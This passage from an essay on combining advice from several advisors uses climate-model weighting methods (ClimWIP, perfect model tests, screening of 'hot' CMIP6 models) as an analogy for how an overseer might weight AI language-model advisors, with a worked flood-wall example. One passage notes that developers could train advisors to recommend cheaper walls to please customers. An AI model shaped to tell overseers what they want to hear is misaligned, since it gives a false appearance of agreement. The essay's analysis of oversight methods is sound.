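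In a 2010 blog post, *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble*, Annan calls the truth-centred reading completely implausible, because modellers who don't know the truth have no way to scatter their models evenly around it. Annan and Hargreaves had used the CMIP3 models to test the alternative, that the truth is like another draw from the same distribution as the models. At each place, they ranked the observed temperature, rainfall or air pressure among the models' values. If the alternative were right, every rank would be equally common. The ranks were close to even, with slightly too many in the middle, so the models' spread was if anything too wide. Annan concluded that weighting the models equally was a reasonable starting point, but accepted that the test did not show that they predict the future well.

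An overseer could rank the true answers to past questions among the advisors' estimates in the same way. If the truth often fell outside all of them, the advisors would share a bias or have too narrow a spread. Even if the town's five advisors passed this test, the right height would have a one in three chance of being outside their range and a one in six chance of being above 4.5 metres. If A, B and C are really one advisor, the chance that it is above 4.5 metres rises to one in four.

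### The dispute over model democracy

In *The end of model democracy?* (2010), the climate scientist Reto Knutti questioned giving every climate model an equal vote. He objected that equal votes treat the models as equally plausible and independent, when some simulate the climate better than others and many share code. Knutti and colleagues point out that scientists already depart from equal votes whenever they retire an old model, which gives it a weight of zero. They also found that the average of a few of the best models had smaller temperature errors than the average of all of them, although they used the same observations to pick the best models and to measure the errors.

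Defenders of equal weights reply that a model that simulates the present well may not predict the future well. Knutti and colleagues found that in most places on land, the models' accuracy on present temperature explained less than 20% of the differences in their predicted warming. Christensen, Kjellström and colleagues (2010), in *Weight assignment in regional climate models*, found no compelling evidence that performance weights described the average climate better than equal weights did. Weigel concludes that equal weights may be safer and more transparent for many purposes, unless there is a clear link between what scientists can observe and what they want to predict.

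Knutti (2017) acknowledges that scientists disagree on how to turn a model's past performance into a measure of its skill at projection, and that relying on a few models is risky, but does not consider this a decisive argument against weighting. An overseer can choose a middle option between equal weights and a single favourite, because a small shift towards the advisors judged better also limits the damage if that judgement is wrong.

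Defenders of equal weights have a weaker answer to the problem of duplicate models. Weigel concedes that duplicates make one vote per model unequal in practice. But an overseer can correct for known duplicates by giving each base model one vote, without deciding which advisor is most accurate.

Climate scientists have since moved away from giving every model an equal vote. The climate science blog RealClimate (2021) wrote that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's latest report had "finally buried" model democracy. The blog said that the very high climate sensitivities of some new models did not affect the report's projections.

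### Simple averages of language models

Equal weights have had mixed results with AI advisors. Douven asked 15 language models for the probability that statements about current events would turn out true, without letting them search the internet. The main test used 94 statements that were settled after all the models' training data ended. The plain average of the models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better. Two rules trained on 160 earlier statements to combine the models' probabilities did better. A logistic regression scored 0.241 and a small neural network scored 0.264, and both also beat every individual model.

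However, a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than both the plain average and the neural network. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%. Douven attributes the improvement to differences between the models' errors, and reports that the regression gave larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the rest, not to the most accurate ones. A simple formula based on the difference between two models' probabilities scored 0.243, but it can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so its score fits either explanation.

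The learned rules did extract some information that the average lost. They gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one about 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average, which is no better than chance.

A larger study, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), used forecasts of real events by 70 language models. It combined 1,121 pairs of models, leaving out the most accurate model in each comparison group.

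| Rule for combining a pair | At least as good as both members | At least as good as the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66% | 6% |
| Learned weights | 96% | 28% |

They learned the weights from about 500 to 1,500 questions per group, far more than the seasonal forecasters had. The advantage may be somewhat overstated, because they divided the questions at random, so closely related ones could end up in both the training and test sets. The learned weights also did not have to add up to one, so they could correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low, but Peng and colleagues report that such corrections to individual models do not generally explain the gains. Combining three to five models was little better than combining two.

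Equal weighting also requires a choice of which advisors to include. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts from five models on 113 questions, using a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best possible team score by about 1.7 points, although two other models were more accurate on their own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. These differences are only rough, since the teams were chosen and scored on the same questions.

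Averaging can also do worse than the best advisor. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat both an ensemble of all 20 models and an ensemble of the top three. To benefit from this, an overseer would have needed to identify that model before the results came in.

The town should therefore rely more on equal weights when it can check fewer relevant answers. It could score its advisors on several hundred daily water levels and learn useful weights for predicting tomorrow's level. But it may have records of only five or ten storms severe enough to test the new wall, too few to show reliably whether D is better than E.

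## Weights for performance and independence

Giving each base model one vote corrects for duplicates the overseer knows about, but not for advisors that resemble each other for unknown reasons. It also gives an advisor with a poor record as much say as one with a good record. Climate scientists adjust for both resemblance and performance with a formula called ClimWIP (climate model weighting by independence and performance). Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) used it to project Arctic sea ice in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied a later version to global warming in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*.

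Both built on *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015). More than a quarter of the models in that study used some version of the same atmosphere component. The simple remedy of keeping one model per institution would drop a distinct model whenever an institution published two quite different ones, and it would miss code that institutions share with each other. Giving each AI developer one vote would have the same two faults. Sanderson and colleagues instead judged similarity from the models' output, using average temperature, rainfall, air pressure and four other quantities.

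Brunner and colleagues mention a 2002 method by Filippo Giorgi and Linda Mearns that gives more weight, not less, to models close to the ensemble average, because it takes similarity as a sign of reliability. Under that rule, the town's three related advisors would raise one another's weights, and E would lose weight for standing alone.

### The formula term by term

The weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ / s_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ / s_S)²)),

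where the sum runs over every other model j. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The constants s_D and s_S, called widths here, set how large a distance has to be before it matters. The analyst finally divides each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

The numerator is the performance weight. It is 1 for a model that matches the observations exactly, and it falls to 0.78 at a distance of half s_D, 0.37 at s_D and 0.02 at twice s_D.

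Knutti and colleagues call the denominator the "effective repetition" of a model. The 1 represents the model itself, and every other model adds between 0 (if it is very different) and 1 (if it is identical). Two identical models each have a denominator of 2, so together they count as one. Two models at a distance of exactly s_S each have a denominator of 1.37, so together they count as about one and a half.

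Each distance is a root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared gap between two maps. For D, Brunner and colleagues compared the models with observations from 1980 to 2014 on five quantities. The temperature trend counted for half, and the geographical patterns and variability of temperature and air pressure made up the rest. Using several quantities makes a model less likely to earn a high weight by matching one of them by luck.

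S is calculated from different quantities than D: maps of average temperature and pressure. Being too warm everywhere by the same amount does not affect a model's D, because such offsets are not correlated with the warming a model projects. It does affect S, because an offset shared by two models suggests a shared origin.

### Weighting the flood-wall advice

Suppose the town has tested its advisors on past water levels. Their distances from the right answers, divided by s_D, are 0.5 for A, B and C, 0.7 for D and 1.0 for E. The distance between any two members of the family of A, B and C, divided by s_S, is 0.2. All other distances between advisors are too large to add anything to the denominators.

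| Advisor | Height | Performance term | Effective repetition | Share, performance only | Share, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 m | 0.78 | 2.92 | 23.5% | 15.0% |
| B | 2.2 m | 0.78 | 2.92 | 23.5% | 15.0% |
| C | 2.2 m | 0.78 | 2.92 | 23.5% | 15.0% |
| D | 3.0 m | 0.61 | 1.00 | 18.5% | 34.4% |
| E | 4.5 m | 0.37 | 1.00 | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Weighted mean | | | | 2.58 m | 2.94 m |

Performance weights alone lower the average wall height from 2.8 metres, the unweighted figure, to 2.58, because the base model with the best record also has three votes. Adding the independence term reduces those three votes to the equivalent of 1.03, which raises the average to 2.94 metres. The independence term alone would give 3.21 metres, almost the same as one vote per base model.

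Weighting by performance while ignoring duplicates can therefore be worse than not weighting at all. Abramowitz and colleagues report a case from climate science in which the average of models chosen only for their performance was less accurate than the average of models chosen at random.

### Setting the two widths

Researchers can set s_S using repeated runs of the same model. Modelling centres often run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions, so the runs differ only through chance variation in the simulated weather. The distances between these runs show how far apart two copies of one model can be. Brunner and colleagues used such runs to arrive at an s_S of 0.54.

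The independence term has no effect if s_S is tiny, because no two models count as similar, or if it is huge, because every model counts as a copy of all the others and they all have the same denominator. In both cases the town's figure would return to 2.58 metres.

The choice of s_D matters more. A small value gives nearly all the weight to a few models, and a large one makes the performance weights nearly equal. The next table keeps the town's independence term and changes only s_D.

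| s_D | Weighted mean | Weighted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Half the original value | 2.46 m | 0.53 m |
| Original value | 2.94 m | 0.88 m |
| Twice the original value | 3.14 m | 0.95 m |

If the right height were 4 metres, it would be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with the original width, but 2.9 with the smaller one. The smaller width makes the advice look much more precise, even though there is no new evidence about the sea.

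Some methods need no such constant. Sierra and Muñoz (2025), in *An information-theoretic approach to obtain ensemble averages from Earth system models*, make each model's weight inversely proportional to its mean squared error. For the town, this would give 2.43 metres without an independence term. But an advisor with a nearly perfect score on a short test would get almost all the weight. Sierra and Muñoz also calculate separate weights for each grid cell, so that a model counts for more in the places it simulates well. The town could similarly give one advisor more weight on waves and another more weight on sinking land, if it had enough test questions on each.

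### The perfect model test

Climate scientists can't wait until 2100 to find out whether their weights were too aggressive, so they use a *perfect model test*, in which one model stands in for reality. The analyst removes that model from the ensemble, treats its simulation of the past as the observations, and weights the other models by how closely they match it. The analyst then compares the weighted ensemble's prediction of the future with the removed model's own simulation of it, and repeats the test with each model in turn.

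Knutti and colleagues used this test to choose s_D for September sea ice in the Arctic. Equal weights were hard to defend, since some models simulated almost no September ice in the present, while others simulated more ice in 2100 than satellites observe today. Judged only by the correlation between predicted and "true" ice, a very small s_D performed best. But correlation ignores the stated range, so they also required the "true" ice extent to fall within the weighted models' 5–95% range in about 90% of cases. This ruled out any s_D below 0.37.

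This requirement guards against overconfidence. As s_D shrinks, the range narrows around the few models that best match the simulated past. If those models do not also match the future, the "truth" falls outside the range too often, and the analyst knows the width is too small.

Closely related models make the test too easy, because each can predict the other's future almost perfectly. When Knutti and colleagues used only one model per institution, the smallest acceptable s_D rose from 0.37 to 0.57, which would widen the ranges by about 20%. They kept 0.37, arguing that the higher value might be too cautious.

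Brunner and colleagues used a similar rule and chose an s_D of 0.43. Because they had set this width using the CMIP6 models, they ran a second test in which they treated each of 27 models from the previous generation, CMIP5, as reality in turn. Each time, they left out that model's direct successors in CMIP6. They scored the forecasts with a measure that rewards placing probability close to the actual outcome.

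Weighting improved the score by 17% on average, but made it worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. In the worst case, the weights lowered the projected warming, but the model treated as reality warmed more than the unweighted average. The 17% may also somewhat overstate the benefit, because the largest gains often came when the model treated as reality was far from the rest of the ensemble, and Brunner and colleagues expect the real climate to be closer to the average.

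They then weighted 33 CMIP6 models by real observations. Under a very high emissions scenario, this lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. The likely range (66% probability) narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C. The best model got about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three worst each got less than a twentieth of an equal share. The average fell mainly because some of the models that warm most had low performance weights. The independence term usually changed a model's weight by less than half, but it more than doubled the weight of MIROC6, an unusual Japanese model.

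Abramowitz and colleagues call the perfect model test necessary but not sufficient. If every model leaves out the same process, so does the model standing in for reality, and the test can't reveal the omission. The test can still show that a score is a poor guide to the future. In one study they review, models selected for accuracy on average temperature kept their advantage in the simulated future, but models selected for accuracy on the temperature trend did not.

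A single success may also be luck. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) proposes a perfect model test for climate models that learn from data, and warns that such a model might pass by chance if the simulated future differs little from the simulated past. The proposed test uses three other climate models as stand-ins for reality, and the models being tested may not train on the output of those three for the test period.

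Researchers have also applied ClimWIP and similar methods to other subjects, including Antarctic ozone and the Greenland ice sheet (*Model weighting for ISMIP6 Greenland based on observations and similarity among models*). But Katzenberger and colleagues report that most studies still use equal weights.

### Penalising advisors for being right

The main objection to the independence term is that two models can be similar either because they share an error or because they are both right. Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a map on which two models lie close together. If the observations are far away, the closeness suggests a shared fault. If the observations lie between them, both models are accurate and there is little reason to call them dependent. The denominator of the ClimWIP formula is the same in both cases because it does not include the observations.

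An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose several unrelated advisors answer every test question perfectly, so their answers are identical, while one poor advisor, at a distance of s_D from the truth, has no near neighbours.

| Perfect advisors | Poor advisor's share, performance only | Poor advisor's share, both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 16% | 27% |
| 10 | 4% | 27% |

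The independence term counts all the perfect advisors as one, so the poor advisor keeps 27% of the weight no matter how many perfect advisors there are.

Knutti and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that climate models are not yet good enough for it to matter much. In their study, models were typically much farther from the observations than duplicates were from each other, so models that were very close together were probably copies. Their results also changed little when they varied the strength of the independence term.

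Brunner and colleagues checked whether the term penalises the right models. When they grouped the models by S, those with the same origin or known shared components were always grouped together. They also added duplicates to the ensemble. A second copy of MIROC6, which has no close relatives, cut the original's weight by almost half and did not affect the other models. A second copy of a German model with many relatives cut the original's weight by only about 20% and also affected several other models. Most of these shared components with the German model, but one, MRI-ESM2-0, had no obvious connection to it. MRI-ESM2-0 may have an undocumented link to the German model, or its weight may have fallen only because the two give similar results.

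A third reply is to change the measure. Abramowitz and colleagues describe schemes that adjust the penalty for similarity according to how closely a model matches the observations. Others compare the models' errors instead of their outputs.

The first reply is weaker for AI advisors because many of them are accurate enough for their answers to converge. Two independent advisors that are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of questions. Two near-copies that are each right only 70% of the time might also agree on 90%, which makes the two pairs about equally close when measured by their answers. But both independent advisors are wrong on 0.25% of questions, and both near-copies are wrong on at least 25%, so an overseer can easily tell the pairs apart by comparing errors.

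With numerical estimates, the overseer also has to replace the distance between advisors' answers with the correlation between their errors. If advisor A says 2.1 metres and D says 3.0, their answers are 0.9 metres apart. Subtracting the true height from both gives errors that are also 0.9 metres apart, whatever that height is. The correlation between their errors over many questions does depend on the true values, but it doesn't reveal any constant bias they share.

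### Fitting the ensemble as a whole

*On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, June 2026) distinguishes two ways to choose performance weights. *Individual* weighting, which includes ClimWIP, scores each model separately. *Ensemble* weighting searches for the set of weights that makes the models' combined result best match the observations, so a model's weight depends on what it adds to the others.

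A small example shows the difference. Advisor X predicted the first of two past storms exactly and was 1 metre too low on the second. Advisor Y was 1 metre too low on the first and exact on the second. If X has weight w and Y has the rest, the combination is too low by 1 − w on the first storm and by w on the second. Its total squared error is

(1 − w)² + w²,

which is smallest when w is one half. Now add nine copies of Y. Individual weighting without an independence term gives all eleven advisors the same weight because they have equally good records. X's weight falls to 1/11, and the total squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.83. In ensemble weighting, only the combined weight of Y and its copies affects the error, so X keeps one half.

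Grusdt and colleagues found the same pattern when they built two artificial climate models, one perfect in the eastern hemisphere and the other in the western, and added copies of the second. They got similar results with two real models. They conclude that ensemble weighting arguably makes separate independence weights unnecessary.

The individual weights in these tests had no independence term, so the comparison does not show that ensemble weighting handles copies better than the full ClimWIP formula. With that term, nine exact copies of Y would also leave X with half the weight. The advantage of ensemble weighting is clearer when good advisors converge. In the earlier case with several perfect advisors and one poor one, any weight on the poor advisor makes the combination less accurate, so the fit would give it almost no weight, compared with 27% in ClimWIP. Neither method can show whether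 two models reach similar results through the same processes.

Ensemble weights are harder to interpret as scores for individual advisors. Grusdt and colleagues calculate a probability distribution over possible sets of weights, and one set might give two copies of the same model 20% and 0%. The copies are interchangeable, so this difference doesn't mean that one is better than the other, and only their average weights over all the sets are informative.

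Ensemble weighting also tends to understate uncertainty. An average of several models is less extreme than most of the models themselves, so a collection of weighted averages covers a narrower range than the original ensemble. The size of this effect depends on the prior, which is the distribution of weights that the analyst assumes before looking at any observations. Grusdt and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for weights that add up to one. It has a constant, α, that controls how equal the weights tend to be. For N models,

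standard deviation of the weighted averages = standard deviation of the models / √(Nα + 1).

With 38 models, the averages have only 16% of the models' standard deviation when α = 1, but 71% when α = 1/38. Both priors treat all the models alike on average, so neither looks biased.

When Grusdt and colleagues projected warming with 38 CMIP6 models and the wider prior, the unweighted range was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range from the prior alone, so the prior had narrowed the range by about a quarter before they used any evidence. With α = 1, the range was already very narrow and the evidence made almost no difference. They recommend setting α to 1/N and publishing the projection from the prior weights next to the final one, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from the evidence. Under the recommended prior, the standard deviation of the town's five recommendations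 would fall from 0.91 to 0.64 metres before the town had marked any answers.

Douven used logistic regression to weight an ensemble of AI advisors, and Peng and colleagues learned weights for pairs of models. Both used many more questions than the town has relevant storms. Abramowitz and colleagues mention a rough rule of ten data points per model, which would mean 50 storms for five advisors. With five or ten storms, the result would depend heavily on the prior.

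### What an overseer would use instead of observations

ClimWIP itself appears to be untested on AI advisors, so applying it to them relies on analogy. Each of its components has a possible counterpart in that setting.

| In ClimWIP | For AI advisors |
|---|---|
| Observations of the past climate | Questions whose answers the overseer knows and the advisors have not seen |
| Several climate quantities | Several kinds of question that bear on the decision |
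| Repeated runs of one model | Fresh sessions with one advisor |
| Distance between two models | Correlation between two advisors' errors |
| A model that plays reality | An advisor whose answers play the truth |

The choice of questions matters most. The town could ask about average water levels, year-to-year variation, past storm surges and the rate at which the land is sinking. If ten questions all depended on the same tide gauge, the town would count one skill ten times. Grusdt and colleagues warn of the same problem with related climate quantities.

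Sources differ on how to combine several kinds of test. In an artificial example, Grusdt and colleagues got a smaller error by fitting the weights to two quantities at once than by fitting them separately and averaging the weights. But *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that optimising for one variable worsened the results for others and gave ranges that were too narrow. Accuracy and uncertainty both improved only when the researchers optimised for several variables separately and merged the results. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns the error of the average and the second also concerns the range. An overseer who needs to know how bad the worst case could be has more reason to optimise separately and merge the results at the end.

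Fresh sessions would show how much an advisor's answers vary by chance. If A's recommendation typically changes by 0.1 metres between sessions, a difference of 0.1 metres between A and B is no evidence that they are different advisors. The overseer should also average each advisor's score over several sessions, as Brunner and colleagues do with repeated model runs, so that one lucky session does not give it a high weight.

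A "perfect advisor test" would work like the perfect model test. The town would treat one advisor's answers to the test questions, say D's, as correct, weight the other advisors by how well they matched, and check whether their weighted range contained D's recommended wall height. It would need to use only one of A, B and C, because their answers would predict each other's too easily. That leaves three advisors to treat as correct in turn, and three cases are too few to show whether an 80% range contains the "true" height 80% of the time. Asking about many stretches of coast would give more cases, but all the answers would still come from the same three base models.

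Unlike climate scientists, the town can test its weights against real events. It can set the weights using half of its past water levels, then check them against the other half or against the next month's levels. These tests can reveal an error that all the advisors share, which a perfect advisor test can't. But they mostly cover ordinary tides, not the rare storms that the wall is for.

Knutti and colleagues argue that weights based on irrelevant tests do little harm in a large ensemble, because they are in effect random and barely change the average. With few models, random weights can change the result considerably, and an overseer will usually have few advisors. Knutti and colleagues also ask scientists to publish unweighted results alongside weighted ones and to show how much the results depend on their choices. The town's engineers would therefore report the weighted average of 2.94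 metres, the plain average of 2.8, and the range from 2.46 to 3.14 that comes from changing s_D. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest recommendations, so no set of weights can produce a figure of 5 metres, even if the town needs a wall that high.

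## Discounting an advisor because of its answer

The performance weights in the previous section depend on how well an advisor answers test questions. An overseer can also discount an advisor because of the recommendation itself. The town's engineers might decide that E's 4.5 metres is too high, drop it, and average the other four recommendations, which gives 2.4 metres. Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over "hot" models, which project more warming than other evidence supports.

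### The hot models of CMIP6

Scientists measure a climate model's response to carbon dioxide in two ways. *Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. The *transient climate response* is the warming at the time of doubling when carbon dioxide rises gradually, and it is smaller because the oceans are still absorbing heat.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave 3 °C as its best estimate of equilibrium sensitivity in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021). Its likely range (66% probability) was 2.5 to 4 °C, and its very likely range (90%) was 2 to 5 °C. The US Geological Survey guide *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles* (Boyles, Nikiel and colleagues, 2024) describes this estimate as independent of the CMIP6 models' output. The estimate draws on measured warming, ancient climates, the physics of individual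 processes, and statistical links between the present climate and future warming. It is not fully independent, because scientists find such links by comparing models.

Many CMIP6 models fell outside these ranges. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18% had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. Boyles and colleagues attribute the high values mainly to the way the models represent clouds. Several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and the ones tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

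The IPCC therefore replaced the raw model range with what it called assessed warming. It averaged the ranges from three studies that had weighted CMIP6 models by their agreement with observed warming. It then combined the result with projections from an emulator, a simple and fast climate model, set to match the IPCC's own estimate of sensitivity. Assessed warming in 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario.

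The IPCC published such projections only for global temperature and sea level, so a researcher studying local rainfall still had to use the models. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues advised such researchers to screen out models whose sensitivity was too high or too low. They explain in Carbon Brief that screening on the transient response reproduces the IPCC's assessed warming and removes fewer models than screening on equilibrium sensitivity.

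| Measure used for the screen | Range kept | CMIP6 models removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transient climate response | 1.4–2.2 °C | 40% |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity | 2.5–4 °C | 60% |

Hausfather and colleagues suggested keeping the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes, because the IPCC could not rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C.

They also offered a way to keep every model. A researcher can compare what the models project once the world has warmed by 2 °C, rather than what they project for 2100. A hot model reaches 2 °C sooner, but its rainfall projection for that point may be as credible as any other model's. The method has limits, because the speed of warming can affect the result and governments also need to know when each level of warming will arrive.

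The town could split its own question in the same way. Suppose A's 2.1 metres includes 0.3 metres for sea-level rise and E's 4.5 includes 1.5. If the engineers ask both to assume a rise of 0.5 metres, A's answer becomes 2.3 metres and E's becomes 3.5. Half the disagreement was about sea-level rise, which the engineers can investigate separately.

### Whether the discount improves other predictions

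A model that is wrong about global temperature may still be right about something else. In *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperature and examined the effect on three other predictions. They concluded that how much this improves predictive skill depends on the case.

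- Global average rainfall: the prediction improved, but could be overconfident.
- Regional temperature: errors fell across most of the world, though not significantly in some regions.
- Regional rainfall: the reduction in error varied from place to place.

The result for global rainfall may depend on the details of the method. In a 2022 poster, *Evaluating Constraints on Future Climate Change Based on Model Skill*, the same researchers had used a perfect model test and found no improvement in rainfall predictions.

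Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024), in *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity*, tested whether models with higher climate sensitivity project larger changes in heavy monsoon rain, drought and fire weather. They used 18 models and ten combinations of hazard and region, and repeated each test with different selections of runs because some models had several. The link with sensitivity was significant in every selection for fire weather in the Amazon and in 84% of selections for monsoon rain in India. For drought, it was significant in only about 4% of selections in each of the three regions. In western North America, the most sensitive model projected the smallest change in fire weather.

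With so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.47 would count as significant, so weaker links may exist. But Swaminathan and colleagues cite a separate study of how well 24 models simulate present-day monsoons. The five best had sensitivities of 5.36, 5.16, 4.68, 2.6 and 2.49 °C. A screen of 2.5 to 4 °C would reject four of them, including one that misses the lower limit by 0.01 °C.

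The Government of British Columbia accepted this kind of loss when it chose eight models for regional projections. It concedes in its guidance that the choice discards valuable information from advanced models such as UKESM1, one of the five best at simulating monsoons. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) opposed the practice in a *Nature* reply, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*.

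So a poor sea-level figure from E would be a weak reason for the town to ignore E's advice on waves. The engineers would first need to know whether advisors that do badly on sea level also tend to do badly on waves.

### What a screen leaves unexplained

The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts screening as a stopgap but objects that it does not explain why models built on physics project too much warming. After screening, the global temperature estimate comes from other sources, and the models only add regional detail to it.

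The post also warns that a good result can come from errors that cancel. Developers can tune a model that simulates clouds poorly until it matches recent warming, but the errors may not cancel in a warmer climate. A model that simulates clouds better but is tuned less successfully could look worse. Suppose an advisor overestimates wave height by 1 metre and underestimates sea-level rise by 1 metre, so it recommends the right wall height. If its developer corrects only the sea-level error, the recommended wall becomes 1 metre too high. A test that screens advisors by the wall height they recommend would accept this advisor before the improvement and might reject it afterwards.

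Screens also change what developers aim for. The post predicts that climate modellers will tune their models to whatever measure is used to select good models, and suggests setting minimum standards on several measures instead. AI developers have a similar incentive. If customers stop using advisors that recommend expensive walls, developers can win those customers back by training the advisors to recommend cheaper walls. The overseer would then see more agreement among the advisors without any new evidence about floods.

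Boyles and colleagues describe a less strict version of the screen, a 2023 method that keeps all the models but weights them so that their combined sensitivity matches the IPCC's range. The weighted models may be useful for studying rainfall, but they can't be used to check the IPCC's range, because the method assumes that the range is right.

### New evidence on warming, and CMIP7

The observations that scientists used to judge the hot models may have been misleading. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports on a study led by Gergana Gyuleva at ETH Zurich, which found that natural variability, such as the spread of cool water across the Pacific during a La Niña, held down measured warming between 1981 and 2014. Earlier studies had graded the models on exactly this period, and Brunner and colleagues used almost the same one to calculate the weights that reduced the warmest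 models' influence.

Gyuleva's team removed the natural variability and added a second test, based on satellite measurements of the radiation entering and leaving the atmosphere. The models that did well on both tests gave a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, with a best estimate of 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. A screen of 1.4 to 2.2 °C would therefore reject a model that matched the new best estimate.

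Aris opens the article by declaring the discarded models right, which goes further than the scientists quoted in it. Gyuleva says the result needs confirmation from other sources, and Drew Shindell of Duke University is not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test. Even so, the study shows how several gradings can share an error. If the same unusually cool decades biased three studies, averaging them would not remove the bias.

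Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, also estimate somewhat more warming than the IPCC does. They weighted 37 CMIP6 models by observed temperatures instead of by a range of sensitivities chosen in advance. Their estimate of the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide has a higher average and less uncertainty than the IPCC's, though the two ranges overlap substantially. But their analysis covers only the nine years from 2016 to 2024, and natural variability can have a large effect over that time.

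The next generation of models, CMIP7, will allow longer comparisons with observations. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the historical simulations run to the end of 2021 instead of 2014, and that the organisers plan to extend the input data to 2025. A new tool will also let researchers compare models with observations quickly. The paper sets no rule for hot models. The extra years will be a weaker test if developers have already tuned their models to those years.

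Katzenberger and colleagues, whose guidelines are partly for CMIP7 users, advise caution about excluding climate models, because removing a rare but plausible outcome can leave planners unprepared for it. They consider exclusion most justified when a model is known to be deeply flawed.

### Three grounds for discounting advisor E

The engineers could discount E because its answer conflicts with independent evidence, is far from what they believed beforehand, or is far from the other advisors' answers. These reasons are easy to confuse because all three might apply to an answer of 4.5 metres.

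**Independent evidence** is the best ground for discounting an advisor, but the engineers have to check the evidence as well as E. Suppose E's method implies that the sea should have overtopped the present wall ten times in the past 35 years, the other advisors' methods imply five times, and the town recorded five. If floods occur independently, this record is 4.6 times as likely if the others are right than if E is. But if those 35 years were unusually calm, with 30% fewer floods than normal, the methods would imply 7 and 3.5 floods. A record of five would then be almost equally likely under both and would hardly count against E, much as Gyuleva's correction weakened the case against the hot models.

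**Prior belief** can also be a legitimate ground for discounting an advisor. Suppose the engineers think E is 80% likely to be reliable on such questions. A reliable advisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. E then says that the town needs a wall higher than 4 metres.

| Chance the town needs more than 4 m, before E's answer | The same chance after E's answer | Chance that E is reliable, after its answer |
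|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% | 59% |
| 1% | 4% | 46% |

The less likely the engineers thought a high wall was, the more E's answer counts against E. But in every row, the answer also raises the probability of a high wall, so treating a surprising answer as worthless would discard information.

The engineers must also avoid using their prior belief twice. In the middle row, they might lower E's reliability from 80% to 59% because a high wall seemed unlikely, then use the lower figure to decide how much E's answer should move them from 10%. That would give 24% instead of 34%. The lower figure is right for E's next answer, but the calculation for this one already accounts for how unlikely a high wall seemed.

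**Distance from the other advisors** is the weakest ground for discounting an advisor when the others are related. The IPCC's third report, in 2001, left out two models because of their extreme warming. Katzenberger and colleagues cite this decision as an example of favouring models close to the average, and point out that models can be close to the average because they share ancestors.

Suppose the engineers initially see a 50% chance that the town needs more than 4 metres, and each advisor is right 70% of the time. E says yes and the other four say no. If all five make errors independently, E has a 93% chance of being wrong. If A, B and C are really one advisor, E faces only two opposing opinions, and the chance falls to 70%.

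Dropping E because it disagrees with the other four would double-count the base model that A, B and C share. With one vote per base model, the average wall height is 3.2 metres. Without any new evidence about the sea, it falls to 2.8 if A, B and C get separate votes, and to 2.4 if the town then treats their agreement as a reason to remove E.

A statistical rule for outliers would not solve the problem. E is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the five recommendations, so a rule that removed anything beyond 1.5 would exclude it. With one vote per base model, E is only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule would keep it. Three opinions are too few for this rule to identify an outlier, because none of three figures can be more than 1.41 standard deviations from their mean.

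Shared ancestry can also make an extreme answer look common. Six of the CMIP6 models that raised the average sensitivity came from the Hadley Centre family, so the number of hot models was not a reliable guide to the likelihood of strong warming. If three advisors built on E's base model had all recommended 4.5 metres, A might have looked like the outlier instead.

### When an answer is fair evidence against its source

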